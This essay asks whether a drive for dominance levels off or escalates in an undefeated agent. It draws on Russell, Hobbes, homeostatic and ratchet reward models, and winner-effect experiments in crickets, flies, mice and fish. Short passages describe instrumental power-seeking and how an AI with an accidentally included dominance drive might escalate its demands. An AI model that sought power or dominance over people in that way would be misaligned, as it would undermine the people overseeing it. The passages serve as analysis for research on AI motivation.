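# Does a drive for dominance level off or escalate in an agent that never loses?

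## The question and the two models

Some motives fade once they are satisfied. A hungry animal eats until it is full, then takes little interest in food until its stomach is empty again. The wish to rule over others often seems to grow with success, as when a king wins a concession from his neighbour and comes back the next year with a longer list of demands. The drive for dominance, meaning the motivation to gain, keep or display priority over others, could follow either pattern. We can rarely tell which from ordinary lives, because most people and animals lose sooner or later. An agent that never lost would show whether the drive levels off once rank is secure or grows a little stronger with every victory.

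Bertrand Russell's Nobel lecture, *What Desires Are Politically Important?* (1950), drew much the same contrast. Russell observed that a boa constrictor that has eaten enough sleeps until it needs another meal, whereas people have some desires that can never be fully satisfied. He thought the love of power was the strongest of these in the lives of important men, and cited the Prussian general Blücher, who saw Napoleon's palaces in 1814 and called Napoleon a fool for having all this and running after Moscow.

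Russell claimed that only omnipotence could completely satisfy the love of power, and also that this love "is greatly increased by the experience of power". The first claim doesn't imply the second, because a desire with a very distant limit might still weaken a little with each gain. Russell supported both claims with anecdotes rather than measurements, and anecdotes are more likely to be about conquerors like Napoleon than about rulers who never set out to conquer.

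### Terms

Dominance is priority over others that an individual gains by force, by threat, or because others expect it to win a fight. For example, one hen steps aside when another walks up to the feeder. Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, who at the age of ten began recording which of his chickens pecked which, published the first account of such a "pecking order" in 1922. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022), a review of the century's research, gives the definition that most students of animal behaviour now use, which comes from the biologist Carlos Drews. Under this definition, one animal is dominant over another when it consistently wins their repeated encounters and the other comes to yield by default instead of escalating. Dominance in this sense is a relationship between two animals, and it cannot exist unless one of them yields. Because the other animal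 yields by default, an animal with a settled rank may go a long time without a real fight.

Status is the respect, admiration and deference that others give voluntarily. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, give the example of a skilled public speaker whose advice a colleague seeks before a speech. Power is control over outcomes. They illustrate power without status with a supervisor who got his job through nepotism and whose subordinates do not respect him but have to do as he wants. Where the difference matters, power divides into influence, which is control over other people, such as a landlord has over tenants, and autonomy, which is freedom from their control, such as someone has with enough savings to resign tomorrow. Usage varies between fields. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, for instance,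 treats dominance and "prestige" as two routes to high status, and its "prestige" is roughly what status means here.

A drive for dominance is a motivation, separate from the ability to dominate, and a person can have either without the other. A huge man who could frighten everyone in a bar, for example, may have no wish to do so. It is uncertain how widely people share this drive. Anderson and colleagues note that few scholars, if any, have proposed a basic human need to gain influence through fear, and that psychologists mostly treat the wish for power as a trait that is strong in some people and absent in others. They also suggest that some people may turn to intimidation because they have failed to win respect. For these people dominance would be a substitute for respect, and they might give it up if they became respected.

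The winner effect is the increased chance of fighting and winning again after a win. *Combat behaviors predictive of fight outcome in Gromphadorhina portentosa*, a study of cockroaches, describes two main explanations. The winner may raise its estimate of its own fighting ability, or it may give off a signal that deters later opponents. Neither explanation requires the winner to want dominance more than before. *Winner and loser effects are modulated by hormonal states* likens past contests to samples from which an animal learns how its fighting ability compares with others' in the population. If that is all a victory does, the tenth should change behaviour less than the first, because the animal has little left to learn by then.

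An interest can also fade through satiation or habituation. Satiation is losing the desire for something after getting enough of it, as when a diner pushes the plate away. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, as when someone who has moved in beside a railway stops noticing the trains. The standard definition excludes weakening caused by tired muscles or dulled sense organs. According to the list of characteristics in *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)*, a habituated response partly recovers if the stimulus is absent for a while, and weak stimuli lose their effect faster than strong ones.

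Animals also habituate to rewards. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes an experiment in which animals could switch on a light for five seconds by poking their snouts into a hole. When every poke worked, they poked most in the first six minutes of each half-hour session and less after that. When the light was available only at intervals averaging six minutes, this decline became reliable only in the later sessions. Winning might lose its appeal in the same way, and sooner for an agent that wins constantly than for one that wins occasionally. But an agent bored by easy victories could either stop fighting or look for a bigger opponent, so habituation to winning is consistent with both levelling off and escalation.

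### The setpoint model and the ratchet model

In the setpoint model, the drive depends on how far the agent falls short of a target and fades when the agent reaches it, much as a thermostat shuts off the heating once the room is warm. A newcomer that aims for the top place in a group with ten rivals closes part of the gap with each victory, so its drive falls with every win and is gone after the tenth. If its target were a middle rank, it would lose interest after about five wins and fight the remaining rivals only if they started it. Once no rivals remain, the model predicts that the drive will stay off unless a new challenger reopens the gap. An agent of this kind may still defend its place ferociously, so a violent response to a threat is consistent with the model.

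In the ratchet model, each victory strengthens the drive, so after ten wins the same newcomer will attack rivals it would have ignored at the start, or fight over smaller stakes. The basic model doesn't specify whether the stronger drive lasts without new victories. If it does, the agent will look for new opponents once its last rival has gone, or turn on those that have already submitted. Otherwise, the drive will weaken. A moving setpoint, a target that rises toward whatever the agent has already attained, falls between the two models.

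The two models are hard to tell apart from behaviour. A champion who fights constantly may have become champion because he already liked fighting, so comparing winners with losers cannot show that winning strengthens the drive for dominance. Following the same agent through successive wins is more useful. Even then, the agent may fight less only because others have learned to avoid it, and a steady appetite for fighting does not rule out the setpoint model, which predicts it in an agent that has not yet reached its target.

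### Three things that can grow

"Escalation" can mean at least three things. An agent may become readier to fight, want a higher rank than it has, or demand more labour, tribute, obedience or flattery from those below it. These can change separately. A king who has disbanded his army and has nobody above him can still double taxes every year. A boxer can accept every bout he is offered without demanding anything of people outside the ring. Russell's example of well-to-do ladies before 1914 concerns only demands. He said that their pleasure in exercising power over their servants steadily increased with age, though they already ranked above the servants and had no need to fight them.

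Research on animals supports keeping the three apart. Strauss and colleagues recount that when primatologists extended the pecking order from chickens to monkeys and apes, they often used access to food or success in mating as a stand-in for dominance. They then found that aggression, mating and access to food often had little to do with one another. *Dominance in Domestic Dogs* analyses a group of dogs in which high posture, lowered posture and whole-body wagging varied together and tracked rank. Growling, showing teeth and snapping varied separately from these signals, as threat and assault did in an earlier study of captive wolves. On this evidence, a count of snarls is a poor measure of an animal's rank, and probably a worse measure of how much rank the animal wants.

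Fruit flies show another way in which rank and fighting can be separate. *Social hierarchy is established and maintained with distinct acts of aggression* reports that males lunged, throwing themselves at their opponents, almost exclusively after one of them had become dominant, and that the dominant male did nearly all the lunging. Researchers had long thought that lunging helped establish dominance. But when the experimenters paired males from lines bred true for frequent lunging with males from lines that seldom lunged, each kind became dominant about as often as expected by chance. Lunging after winning is hard to reconcile with the idea that aggression stops once rank is secure. However, the contests lasted only 20 minutes, too short to show whether the lunging would have faded over a day, and lunging may well serve to hold a rank that the loser would otherwise contest.

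Evidence about one of these quantities does not settle the others. Winners whom a hormone makes quicker to attack do not necessarily want a higher rank, and a leader who grows more demanding has not necessarily grown more warlike. Evidence about one kind of rank also may not apply to another. Anderson and colleagues suggest that gaining status may intensify the desire for it instead of easing it, which would be a ratchet, but they excluded studies of dominance from their review. People could come to care more about being respected without having a greater wish to be feared.

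### Undefeated and unchallenged

An agent that never loses may be undefeated, meaning it keeps fighting and winning, or unchallenged, meaning it has nobody left to fight. In the ratchet model, each victory strengthens the drive, so the drive escalates while there are rivals to beat but could stop escalating once the last one submits. The setpoint model has the opposite problem with the undefeated agent, whose drive may stay high because each new opponent shows that its place is not yet safe.

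Thomas Hobbes described that second possibility three centuries before Russell's lecture. In *Of the Difference of Manners*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he attributed to people in general a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only when they die. He explained that a man may seek more power because he cannot otherwise be sure of keeping what he has, even if he hopes for no more intense delight and would be content with moderate power. Writers on artificial intelligence now call this instrumental power-seeking, the pursuit of power because it helps with other goals. From outside, an undefeated ruler with this motive looks just like one whose appetite grows with each conquest, and an observer could tell them apart only if they were completely secure. Hobbes thought that once kings have made their power safe at home and abroad, "there succeedeth a new desire", which in some is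 for fame from new conquest, in others for ease and sensual pleasure, and in others for admiration.

An agent that no longer fights may still win victories, depending on what counts as a victory, and an experiment on crickets suggests that a fight is not always necessary. Rillich and Stevenson (2011), in *Winning Fights Induces Hyperaggression via the Action of the Biogenic Amine Octopamine*, took crickets that had never fought and matched each of them twice, five minutes apart, with a cricket that had recently lost and retreated from them. All 62 novices then jerked their bodies as winners do, and 42 per cent sang the song that crickets direct at rivals. When the experimenters paired these novices with each other, their fights lasted a median of 10 seconds, against 4.5 seconds between crickets with no such experience. Their fights also escalated slightly further, in that fewer of them stayed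 mild, although the median level was the same in both groups.

An unchallenged agent may have rivals who always retreat, or no rivals at all. A tyrant whose courtiers back out of the room has no fights, but he sees rivals retreat every day, and if he resembled the crickets, this might keep renewing his readiness to fight. Someone alone on an island has neither fights nor retreats. The crickets showed the effect after two encounters and a short wait, which is little evidence of what happens after a thousand retreats, when habituation could have set in.

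Some researchers are asking related questions about machines as they consider whether to build artificial agents with human-like social drives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes (2026) proposes human social instincts, without traits such as bloodlust and status-seeking, as a starting point for the motives of a future artificial general intelligence that learns much as a brain does. He worries that human honesty and helpfulness may depend on a rough balance of power, in which other people can catch and shame a cheat. He tentatively thinks such motives can survive an extreme imbalance only if the system has the right design. Such an agent might be stronger than everyone around it from the beginning and never meet an equal. If a dominance drive were accidentally included with the kinder instincts, escalation that depended on hard-won fights would not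 start, whereas escalation driven by seeing others give way could start on the first day.

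## What formal models predict

Writing the setpoint and ratchet models as equations makes their predictions more exact, and a few are surprising. For example, a drive that grows with every victory can still level off, and an agent can demand more every year even if its drive never changes.

### Rank as a need with a target

Research on hunger and thirst offers a ready-made form for the setpoint model. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, joined two theories that had each left something out. Theories of homeostasis, the body's regulation of quantities such as temperature and blood sugar, described how an animal corrects a shortage but not how it learns a complicated way of finding food. Reinforcement learning, the theory of how animals and programs learn to choose actions that bring reward, did not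 explain why food is rewarding in the first place. Keramati and Gutkin defined the drive as the distance between the body's present state and its setpoint, and the reward from an event as the amount by which the event shortens that distance:

reward = drive before the event − drive after it

Water rewards a thirsty rat because it brings the rat closer to its setpoint. Once the rat has had enough, another drink takes it past the setpoint, so the drive rises and the reward is negative.

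Keramati and Gutkin's equation raises the distance from the setpoint to a power, and a power greater than one makes the same meal more rewarding to a hungrier animal. Suppose that the drive is the square of the distance, and that an agent wants ten rivals to yield to it. With no submissive rivals, its drive is 100. The first victory lowers the drive to 81, a reward of 19. The second brings a reward of 17, the tenth only 1, the eleventh −1 and the twelfth −3. The reward also depends on how many rivals the agent conquers at once. If eight already yield, conquering two more brings a reward of 4, conquering four brings 0, and conquering six brings −12. Keramati and Gutkin predict that reward will rise and then fall in this way with the size of any outcome that can overshoot a setpoint.

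The first ten rewards add up to 100, the agent's initial drive. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, a study of artificial agents with rewards of this kind, Metoyer (2026) proved that an agent's rewards over an episode can never add up to more than its initial drive. This holds even if the need grows back, because each rise in the drive counts as a negative reward. Suppose that every week one of the ten subordinates becomes willing to challenge the agent again. The agent loses 1 when that happens and earns 1 by beating that subordinate again, so it may fight every week for the rest of its life without any net gain in reward and without fighting any harder.

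An agent of this kind will also seem most ambitious at the beginning. Keramati and Gutkin assume that the agent values early rewards above later ones, so every period away from the target lowers its total reward, and the best plan is to go straight there and stay. Without that assumption, only the first and last states would matter, and an agent that conquered twenty rivals and then released ten would do as well as one that stopped at ten. Meeting other needs can also make rank more attractive for a while, because in their model a shortage of one thing lowers the value of others, as hunger reduces interest in sex. A newcomer that has just secured its food supply might therefore fight harder for rank than it did when hungry, although its target is the same.

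If surplus rank were unpleasant, a king who wanted ten vassals would have to free an eleventh, which seems odd. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) raises the same difficulty about hunger, since an animal that has eaten too much does not try to return to the edge of hunger. It describes a one-sided alternative in which only a shortage counts. An eleventh vassal then adds no reward, so the king has no reason to free him or to look for a twelfth.

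Some psychologists think that people correct for too much rank. The Zurich model, which *Dynamics of personality* (2023) revived and extended, treats power as a need alongside security and arousal. In the version by Norbert Bischof, who originated the model, people become assertive when they have less success than they lay claim to, and submissive when they have more. For example, a new manager who feels promoted beyond his merits might defer to colleagues he could overrule.

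The choice between the two versions matters a great deal if winning is enjoyable for its own sake. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin added a fixed bonus for very tasty food, which the eater receives whether hungry or not. If drive is the squared distance from the setpoint, a bonus of T on gains of size K has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K). If each victory brings a thrill worth 4, the agent that wanted ten submissive rivals stops at twelve, because the twelfth is worth −3 + 4 = 1 and the thirteenth −5 + 4 = −1. In the one-sided version, surplus rank carries no penalty to offset the thrill, so the agent keeps fighting as long as it can find opponents. A drive for dominance that has a target therefore levels off only if surplus rank is penalized or winning loses its thrill.

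Applying these equations to rank is speculative. Keramati and Gutkin restricted their theory to rewards that have a regulatory system in the body, and left social rewards for later work. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, are more hopeful. They cite a brain circuit that seems to keep an animal's social contact in balance, and a proposal that people's financial goals work as setpoints. But needing company is different from needing to be feared, and neither example shows that the brain regulates rank.

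Power basis theory offers a reason why a wish for power might have a target. In *On power and empowerment*, Pratto (2015) asked whether she had more power than the Aztec emperor Montezuma, who could hire an army but could not fly in aeroplanes or listen to Mozart, as she can. If power means control over another person, the two cannot be compared, because they have no relationship. Pratto proposed that power is whatever allows people to fulfil their goals, and that its standard is well-being, since survival is the most basic goal. This definition is broader than control over outcomes because it includes what the surroundings make possible.

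According to the University of Connecticut's *Orientation to Power Basis Theory*, each kind of power serves a particular need. For example, access to resources serves the need for food and warmth, and legitimacy in a community serves the need to belong. By this account, someone who is healthy, well fed and accepted by the neighbours has enough power without dominating anyone, and an additional subordinate is useful only if he helps meet an unmet need.

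The theory also describes how people could keep seeking power after they have enough. Needs recur, and people find it hard to tell their desires from their needs. People can also use one kind of power to gain others, often without using it up, as when colonisers buy weapons with their wealth and use them to take other people's resources. The University of Connecticut page calls the result an upward spiral. The spiral makes power easier to get but doesn't necessarily make anyone want it more. For example, a ruler's territory could double every decade while his desire for territory stayed the same.

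### What each victory adds

In the ratchet model, the outcome depends on how quickly the effect of a victory wears off. Suppose that 80 per cent of the drive survives from one contest to the next, and that each win adds 1 unit:

new drive = 0.8 × old drive + 1

An agent that starts with a drive of 1 rises to 1.8 after its first win, 2.44 after its second and 2.95 after its third. The steps get smaller because the agent loses a fifth of its drive before each win adds 1, and that loss grows with the drive. The drive levels off at 5, where the loss equals the gain. An unusually aggressive agent that starts at 8 falls to 7.4 after its first win and keeps falling towards 5 as it goes on winning. Someone who watched only this agent would probably conclude that winning calms it, although each win raises its drive.

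In a second version, each win adds 30 per cent of the drive's current level instead of a fixed amount. The drive also loses 20 per cent of that level, so each win multiplies it by 1.1. The growth is slow at first, but after 50 wins the drive is about 117 times its starting level. The table shows both versions from a starting drive of 1, through 50 wins and then 10 periods without fights.

| Stage | Each win adds 1 | Each win adds 30% |
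|---|---|---|
| After 10 wins | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| After 50 wins | 5.0 | 117 |
| Then 10 periods with no contests or deference | 0.5 | 12.6 |
| Or 10 periods of deference worth half a win each | 2.8 | 70 |
| Or 10 periods of deference worth a full win each | 5.0 | 304 |

For the first 16 wins, the version that levels off has the higher drive, so a short experiment could mistake it for the more dangerous one. Escalation in the second version also depends on a narrow margin. If each win added 20 per cent, the drive would stay where it started, and if each win added 15 per cent, 50 wins in a row would reduce it to 8 per cent of its original level. Nobody has measured a drive for dominance precisely enough to say whether a win adds more or less than 20 per cent, or whether 20 per cent is the right dividing line for any species.

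The drive also depends on how often the agent fights. If it wins only every second period, its drive grows by a factor of 1.1 and then shrinks by a factor of 0.8, for a net factor of 0.88, so the drive declines even though the agent has never lost. With these numbers, the agent must win in about 70 per cent of periods to keep its drive level. In the fixed-addition version, winning every second period lowers the peak from 5 to about 2.8. Models of how hierarchies form, such as the Bonabeau model, combine gains and fading in a similar way.

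A 117-fold increase is also hard to imagine in a real animal. A cricket that already attacks every rival on sight cannot attack many more. At some point the drive, or at least the behaviour that reveals it, would reach a maximum, and to an observer the drive would seem to level off.

If contests stop, the drive falls by a fifth per period in both versions. It halves in about three periods, and even a drive that has grown 117-fold is back below its starting level after 22. An agent that has beaten everyone and stops fighting should therefore calm down by itself, even in the version where the drive escalates without limit during the fighting. Only measurements of how long winner effects last can show whether this takes hours or years.

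This changes if deference counts as a win, as a beaten rival's retreat seemed to for Rillich and Stevenson's crickets. If a courtier's bow is worth a full victory, a tyrant who never fights stays at 5 in the first version and escalates as fast as a conqueror in the second. If a bow is worth half a victory, his drive settles at 2.5 in the first version and shrinks by 5 per cent per period in the second. Drive keeps growing in the second version only if deference is worth more than two-thirds of a won fight. But a tyrant receives far more bows than a warrior fights battles. In the first version, twenty courtiers whose bows each add 0.1 add 2 units per period, which holds the tyrant's drive at 10, twice the level of a warrior who wins once per period. Habituation could prevent this if the thousandth bow adds much less than the first.

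### A target that rises

In the moving-setpoint model the agent is satisfied for a while each time it gets what it wants. Suppose that a king wants 2 units more tribute than he is used to, and always gets it. Each period his habits then close half the gap between what he was used to and what he has just received:

new habit = old habit + ½ × (tribute received − old habit)

An agent used to 10 units demands 12. After receiving 12, it is used to 11, so it demands 13, and in the next period 14. Its demands rise by 1 unit every period without limit, reaching 62 units after 50 such rises.

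The king's drive has not grown, because he starts every period 2 units short of what he wants. A psychologist who asked him each year how badly he wanted more would hear the same answer, even though his subjects paid more each time. His demands rise each period by the extra amount he wants multiplied by the share of the gap he gets used to, so if he got used to only a tenth of the gap, they would rise by 0.2 units. If he instead wanted 10 per cent more than he was used to, and got used to half the gap, his demands would grow by 5 per cent per period, or more than elevenfold in 50 periods.

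Suppose the kingdom can produce only 20 units. The king gets used to 20, wants 22, and stays 2 units short however long he reigns. He is as dissatisfied at the end as he was at the beginning, even though he has no rivals. An agent with a fixed target would be content with everything there is to have, and perhaps with much less.

Edwards (2018), in *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*, traces the idea that people judge things against what they are used to back to the psychologist Harry Helson. Helson developed it to explain colour vision, and other psychologists and economists later took it up. A grey patch, for example, looks lighter to someone who has been looking at black than to someone who has been looking at white. A related theory, the hedonic treadmill, holds that people's happiness soon returns to neutral after good or bad events.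 *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (2006) revised this theory, arguing that the level people return to is usually not neutral and varies from person to person, partly with temperament.

Adaptation alone does not make demands rise, since a king could get used to his tribute without wanting more. The escalation comes from the assumption that he always wants 2 units more than he is used to. If that margin were zero, his demands would stay where they were. Studies that show only that pleasure fades therefore do not settle whether demands level off or escalate. Models of addiction provide some precedent for the stronger assumption. Keramati and Gutkin suggested that a setpoint that adapts to experience could explain drug tolerance, and Yoshida and colleagues describe a later extension of the theory, with a changing setpoint, that reproduces escalating cocaine use.

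Opponent-process theory leads to a similar result through a different mechanism. Solomon and Corbit (1974), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, proposed that the nervous system automatically opposes strong feelings, whether pleasant or unpleasant. The first reaction follows the event closely. The opposing reaction starts slowly, outlasts the event, and gets stronger with use and weaker with disuse. Suppose a victory produces 10 units of pleasure and the opposing reaction is 2 units at first. The winner feels 8 units of pleasure during the celebrations and 2 units of discomfort afterwards. If repeated victories strengthen the opposing reaction to 9 units, he feels 1 unit of pleasure and then 9 of discomfort, so he now fights mainly to relieve the discomfort between victories.

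Much of the evidence concerns attachments simpler than the need for power. *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation* (Solomon, 1980) describes an experiment in which researchers showed ducklings a moving substitute for their mother for a minute, then took it away for a minute, many times over. The ducklings' distress calls became more frequent over successive absences. Solomon believed that the need for power follows the same laws as addiction, but admitted that nobody yet knew how many such motives show the full pattern.

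If he was right, an undefeated agent would enjoy each victory less and find pauses harder to tolerate, so it would fight more often without necessarily choosing larger opponents. An agent that had run out of rivals would be most restless just after its last victory. The opposing reaction would then weaken with disuse, and the craving would weaken too. In the moving-setpoint model, the king's craving doesn't fade this way because the tribute keeps arriving.

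### Power as insurance

Hobbes argued that people seek more power to keep what they have. In this argument, power is a kind of insurance whose value depends on the danger it removes, so people can seek more of it without a growing drive or a rising target.

Suppose a ruler has a 10 per cent chance of being overthrown this year and would lose something worth 1,000 units if he were. He must give up 1 unit of value for each increment of power, which halves the risk. The first increment cuts the risk by 5 percentage points, so it is worth 50 units. The second is worth 25, the sixth about 1.6 and the seventh less than 0.8, so he stops after six, with a risk of about 0.16 per cent. If he had a thousand times as much to lose, he would stop after sixteen. Each gain weakens his reason to seek another, but he stops only because he has to give something up for more power. If he had to give up nothing,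 as might nearly be true for an agent that always wins easily, even a tiny reduction in risk would be worth having, and he might never stop, even though he would hardly care about further gains.

Hobbes argued in *The Leviathan* that no amount of strength makes a person safe, because the weakest man can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others" in the same danger. Such alliances make conquest partly self-defeating. If each annexation halves a ruler's risk but frightens the neighbours into an alliance that doubles it again, the risk returns to 10 per cent each time. A ruler who foresaw this would stop, but one who did not might keep conquering for decades even though the drive to conquer never grew. Pratto also points to several theories in which people tend to resist domination, so being dominant today does not guarantee being dominant later.

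A perfectly secure ruler would no longer need more power for protection, but he might still seek it. Hobbes wrote that some kings whose power was already secure went on to want fame from new conquest. He also wrote that people want to make sure they can satisfy their future desires. A ruler with no enemies still doesn't know what he will want in twenty years or whether the harvest will fail, and a large stock of general-purpose power would help in either case. He would stop seeking power completely only if he were also safe from accidents and from changes in his own desires.

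He would also need to know that he was safe. If he starts with no idea how likely a revolt is, a standard formula called Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of one next year at 1 in n + 2 after n quiet years. That is 1 per cent after 98 quiet years and 0.1 per cent after 998, and it never reaches zero. Secret plots add to the uncertainty, because a year in which conspirators are still recruiting looks the same as a year without conspirators. An agent could therefore be perfectly secure and never be certain of it. Whether it keeps seeking power depends on whether it treats a very small risk as zero, and on what it would have to give up to gain more power.

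Even an agent with a fixed target can overshoot it when it prepares for a danger that does not come. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature disappeared, because the animals had learned to warm up when the cue appeared. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Similarly, a ruler who has learned that bad harvests lead to revolts might raise troops after every bad harvest, and end up with more soldiers than he wanted if no revolt comes.

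### Observations that would tell the models apart

The most direct test separates winning from rank. An experimenter could let an animal beat a series of strangers, removing each one afterwards so that the animal's rank in its own group stays the same. A drive aimed at a fixed rank should not change, but a drive that ratchets up with each win should grow. The experimenter could also promote the animal without a fight by removing those ranked above it. The setpoint model then predicts a weaker drive, and the moving-setpoint model predicts a drive that weakens and later recovers. The ratchet model predicts no change unless the animals below begin to defer more often and deference counts as a win.

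Fighting success is a poor measure for such a test, because winning may make an animal more confident without strengthening its drive. To measure hunger, experimenters make a rat work harder for each successive portion of food and record when it gives up. Hungrier rats give up later. The same method could measure how hard an animal will work for the chance to meet a rival. The series of wins would have to be long, since in the worked example one ratchet version does not overtake the other until the seventeenth win. Experimenters would also need to record demands separately, because in the moving-setpoint model demands rise while the drive stays flat.

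Insurance as a motive for fighting is easiest to detect by changing only the danger. Suppose a fence separates an animal from its only serious rival, and the animal can see that the fence holds. An animal that fights for security should lose interest in fighting that rival, while one that fights because it enjoys winning should still work for access to him. For human rulers, the equivalent would be a treaty or a mountain range that they trusted to protect them, but historians can rarely establish how much they trusted it.

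A drive for dominance that levels off could fit either of two models. In one, the agent has reached a fixed target. In the other, a ratchet with fading, each win strengthens the drive but the drive also weakens over time. A pause in the contests should distinguish them. Under the ratchet model, the drive weakens during the pause, so the champion returns less eager to fight than before. An agent that has reached a fixed target has no drive left to lose, and it returns more eager if its rank has slipped in the meantime.

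## How long a victory lasts in staged animal contests

To measure a winner effect, experimenters let an animal win a fight and then match it with a new opponent. They record whether it wins again, how soon it attacks, how long the fight lasts and how far it escalates. If they let two animals fight without arranging who wins, the winner may have been the better fighter to begin with, and it would tend to win its next fight even if the first had not changed it. Lan and Hsu (2011), in *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence*, cite an estimate that the winner of such a fight has an 83 per cent chance of being the better fighter.

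Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing at random which animals will win and then rigging the fights, for example by giving each chosen winner a much smaller opponent that has already lost several times. The winners are then no stronger on average than the animals not chosen. Experimenters can also vary the time between fights. A difference that disappears within fifteen minutes must come from something other than strength, which does not change that quickly.

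A defeated animal often avoids fights for hours or days, so a difference between winners and losers may come entirely from the losers. Comparing winners with animals that have not fought is therefore more informative about an agent that never loses.

### The cricket tournaments

Rillich and Stevenson varied the time between fights in *Winning Fights Induces Hyperaggression via the Action of the Biogenic Amine Octopamine*, the study in which crickets became more aggressive after seeing rivals retreat. They ran knockout tournaments between males of equal weight, with winners facing each other in the second and third rounds. They scored each fight from 0, when the crickets avoided each other, to 6, when they grappled, bit and flipped each other over.

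When crickets had five minutes between fights, the median fight lasted 6 seconds in the first round, 8 in the second and 11 in the third. The median score rose from 5 to 6, and nearly all the third-round fights reached grappling. With 20 minutes between fights, the medians were 7, 6 and 5 seconds, and the median score stayed at 5. Both tournaments eliminated weak crickets in the same way, so this cannot explain why fights became fiercer only in the one with five-minute breaks.

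Fights in the faster tournament lasted about a third longer each round. This fits the version of the ratchet model in which each win adds a percentage, but a fixed addition of two or three seconds would fit nearly as well, and two steps are too few to choose between them. The score could not have risen further because it had reached the top of the scale. The 20-minute result is more informative about an undefeated agent. A cricket that won a fight every few minutes might keep its heightened aggression all afternoon, whereas one that won every hour would probably start each fight no more aggressive than a novice.

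### Winning without a fight

In the same study, seeing a rival retreat twice raised the median length of a cricket's next fight by 5.5 seconds, and winning two fights in the faster tournament raised it by 5 seconds. By this rough measure, a retreat had about as much effect as a win. That is well above the two-thirds of a win's effect needed for a tyrant's drive to keep growing in the percentage version of the ratchet model. If people responded the same way, courtiers who backed away could keep a tyrant ready to fight even if he never fought. They would have to do it often, though, because the effect of even a real victory was gone within 20 minutes in crickets.

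However, crickets can become more aggressive without winning. Rillich and Stevenson also separated fighting crickets by hand after four seconds, before either had won. After two such interruptions, the crickets' next fights lasted a median of 11 seconds, although they did not escalate significantly further than fights between novices. In earlier experiments, flying also made crickets more aggressive. A drug that blocks octopamine, the insect counterpart of noradrenaline, abolished the winner effect. These results suggest that part of the effect is general arousal, which wears off by itself and does not require a desire for rank.

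Male olive fruit flies defend single olive leaves, where they court females, by waving their wings, pouncing and boxing with their forelegs. In *Contest experience enhances aggressive behaviour in a fly*, Benelli, Desneux and colleagues (2015) matched experienced males with inexperienced ones. Males that had won without physical contact fought about as intensely, and won about as often, as those that had won by fighting. But males that had lost twice also became more aggressive and more successful than inexperienced males. The flies' own contests decided which males were winners, so the winners may have been better fighters from the start, but that cannot easily explain why the losers improved. Benelli and colleagues also report the same pattern in the Mediterranean fruit fly, where they assigned wins and losses at random. Much of the apparent winner effect in these flies therefore comes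 from having been in a contest, whatever the result.

### What a second or third win adds

In the olive flies, males that had won twice fought longer than males that had won once, but they fought no more intensely and won no more often. The second win therefore mostly lacked the added effect expected if each victory strengthens the drive.

California mice needed more wins before they became more likely to win again, at least by one measure. Oyegbile and Marler (2005), in *Winning fights elevates testosterone levels in California mice*, randomly assigned 40 males to win no fights, one, two or three, with two days between fights. These fights took place in the male's own cage, against a smaller, mildly sedated intruder with a record of losing. In the final test, each male faced an alert, slightly larger stranger that had won a fight the day before. Only the males with three wins beat this stranger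 significantly more often than the males with none.

Other measures changed differently. The mice attacked sooner after a single win, but further wins did not make them any quicker. Their opponents froze in submission sooner the more fights the resident had already won. The number of bites, chases and bouts of wrestling fell with experience, apparently because the fights were over sooner. Winning therefore seems to calm the mice if aggression is measured by bites, but to do the opposite if it is measured by victories. Speed of attack is probably the closest of these measures to a drive, and it levelled off after the first win. But each group had only ten mice, and the behavioural figures come from the 26 that won the final fight, so they leave out the mice whose earlier wins had helped them least.

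The experiment also comes close to separating the effect of winning from that of rank. The mice attacked sooner after beating a series of visitors, even though these wins gave them no lasting subordinates. They may simply have become more confident of winning. They may also have been defending their homes, since California mice show a winner effect only if they won in their own cages, according to *Winner and loser effects are modulated by hormonal states*. That restriction would be odd if every victory strengthened a drive for dominance.

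The clearest sign of diminishing returns comes from the mangrove killifish. Lan and Hsu randomly gave each fish a win or a loss, and a month later gave half of each group a win and the other half a loss. The next day, each fish met an opponent of the same size that had the same result from a month before but had not fought the previous day. The recent win made fish more likely to display and attack first if they had lost a month earlier, but made no detectable difference if they had won.

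This is what one would expect if a fish learns its own fighting ability from its contests, and so learns less from later wins. The explanation also fits Lan and Hsu's finding that once a contest had escalated into mutual attacks, its length depended on how well the fish had fought two months earlier, before the rigged contests, and not on the wins or losses assigned since. The rigged victories affected how readily the fish started a fight but had no detectable effect on how long they could keep fighting.

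### Effects that last for weeks

Pairs of killifish that had both won a rigged contest a month earlier also began displaying and attacking sooner than pairs that had both lost, even though the contest had usually taken less than a minute. In earlier work on the same species, which matched winners and losers with inexperienced opponents, the effects became undetectable within four days. Lan and Hsu think their method is more sensitive because a pair of winners differs more from a pair of losers than a single winner differs from a novice. But since every fish had either won or lost, the difference might be due largely to the losers.

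For *Does losing reduce the tendency to engage with rivals to reach mates?*, Zang, Chung and colleagues (2024) paired male mosquitofish of equal size. They randomly assigned one of each pair to spend a day with a smaller male, making him the winner, and the other to spend it with a larger male, making him the loser. Each male could then reach a group of females only by swimming down a corridor past a transparent cylinder. When the cylinder held a large rival, winners were more likely than losers to set off and reach the females. When it was empty or held a juvenile, the two did about equally well, so winning had not just made the fish bolder in general. The difference had not detectably shrunk after the males spent a week alone. Zang and colleagues note that wild mosquitofish meet others constantly, and newer encounters might wipe out the effect of an old one.

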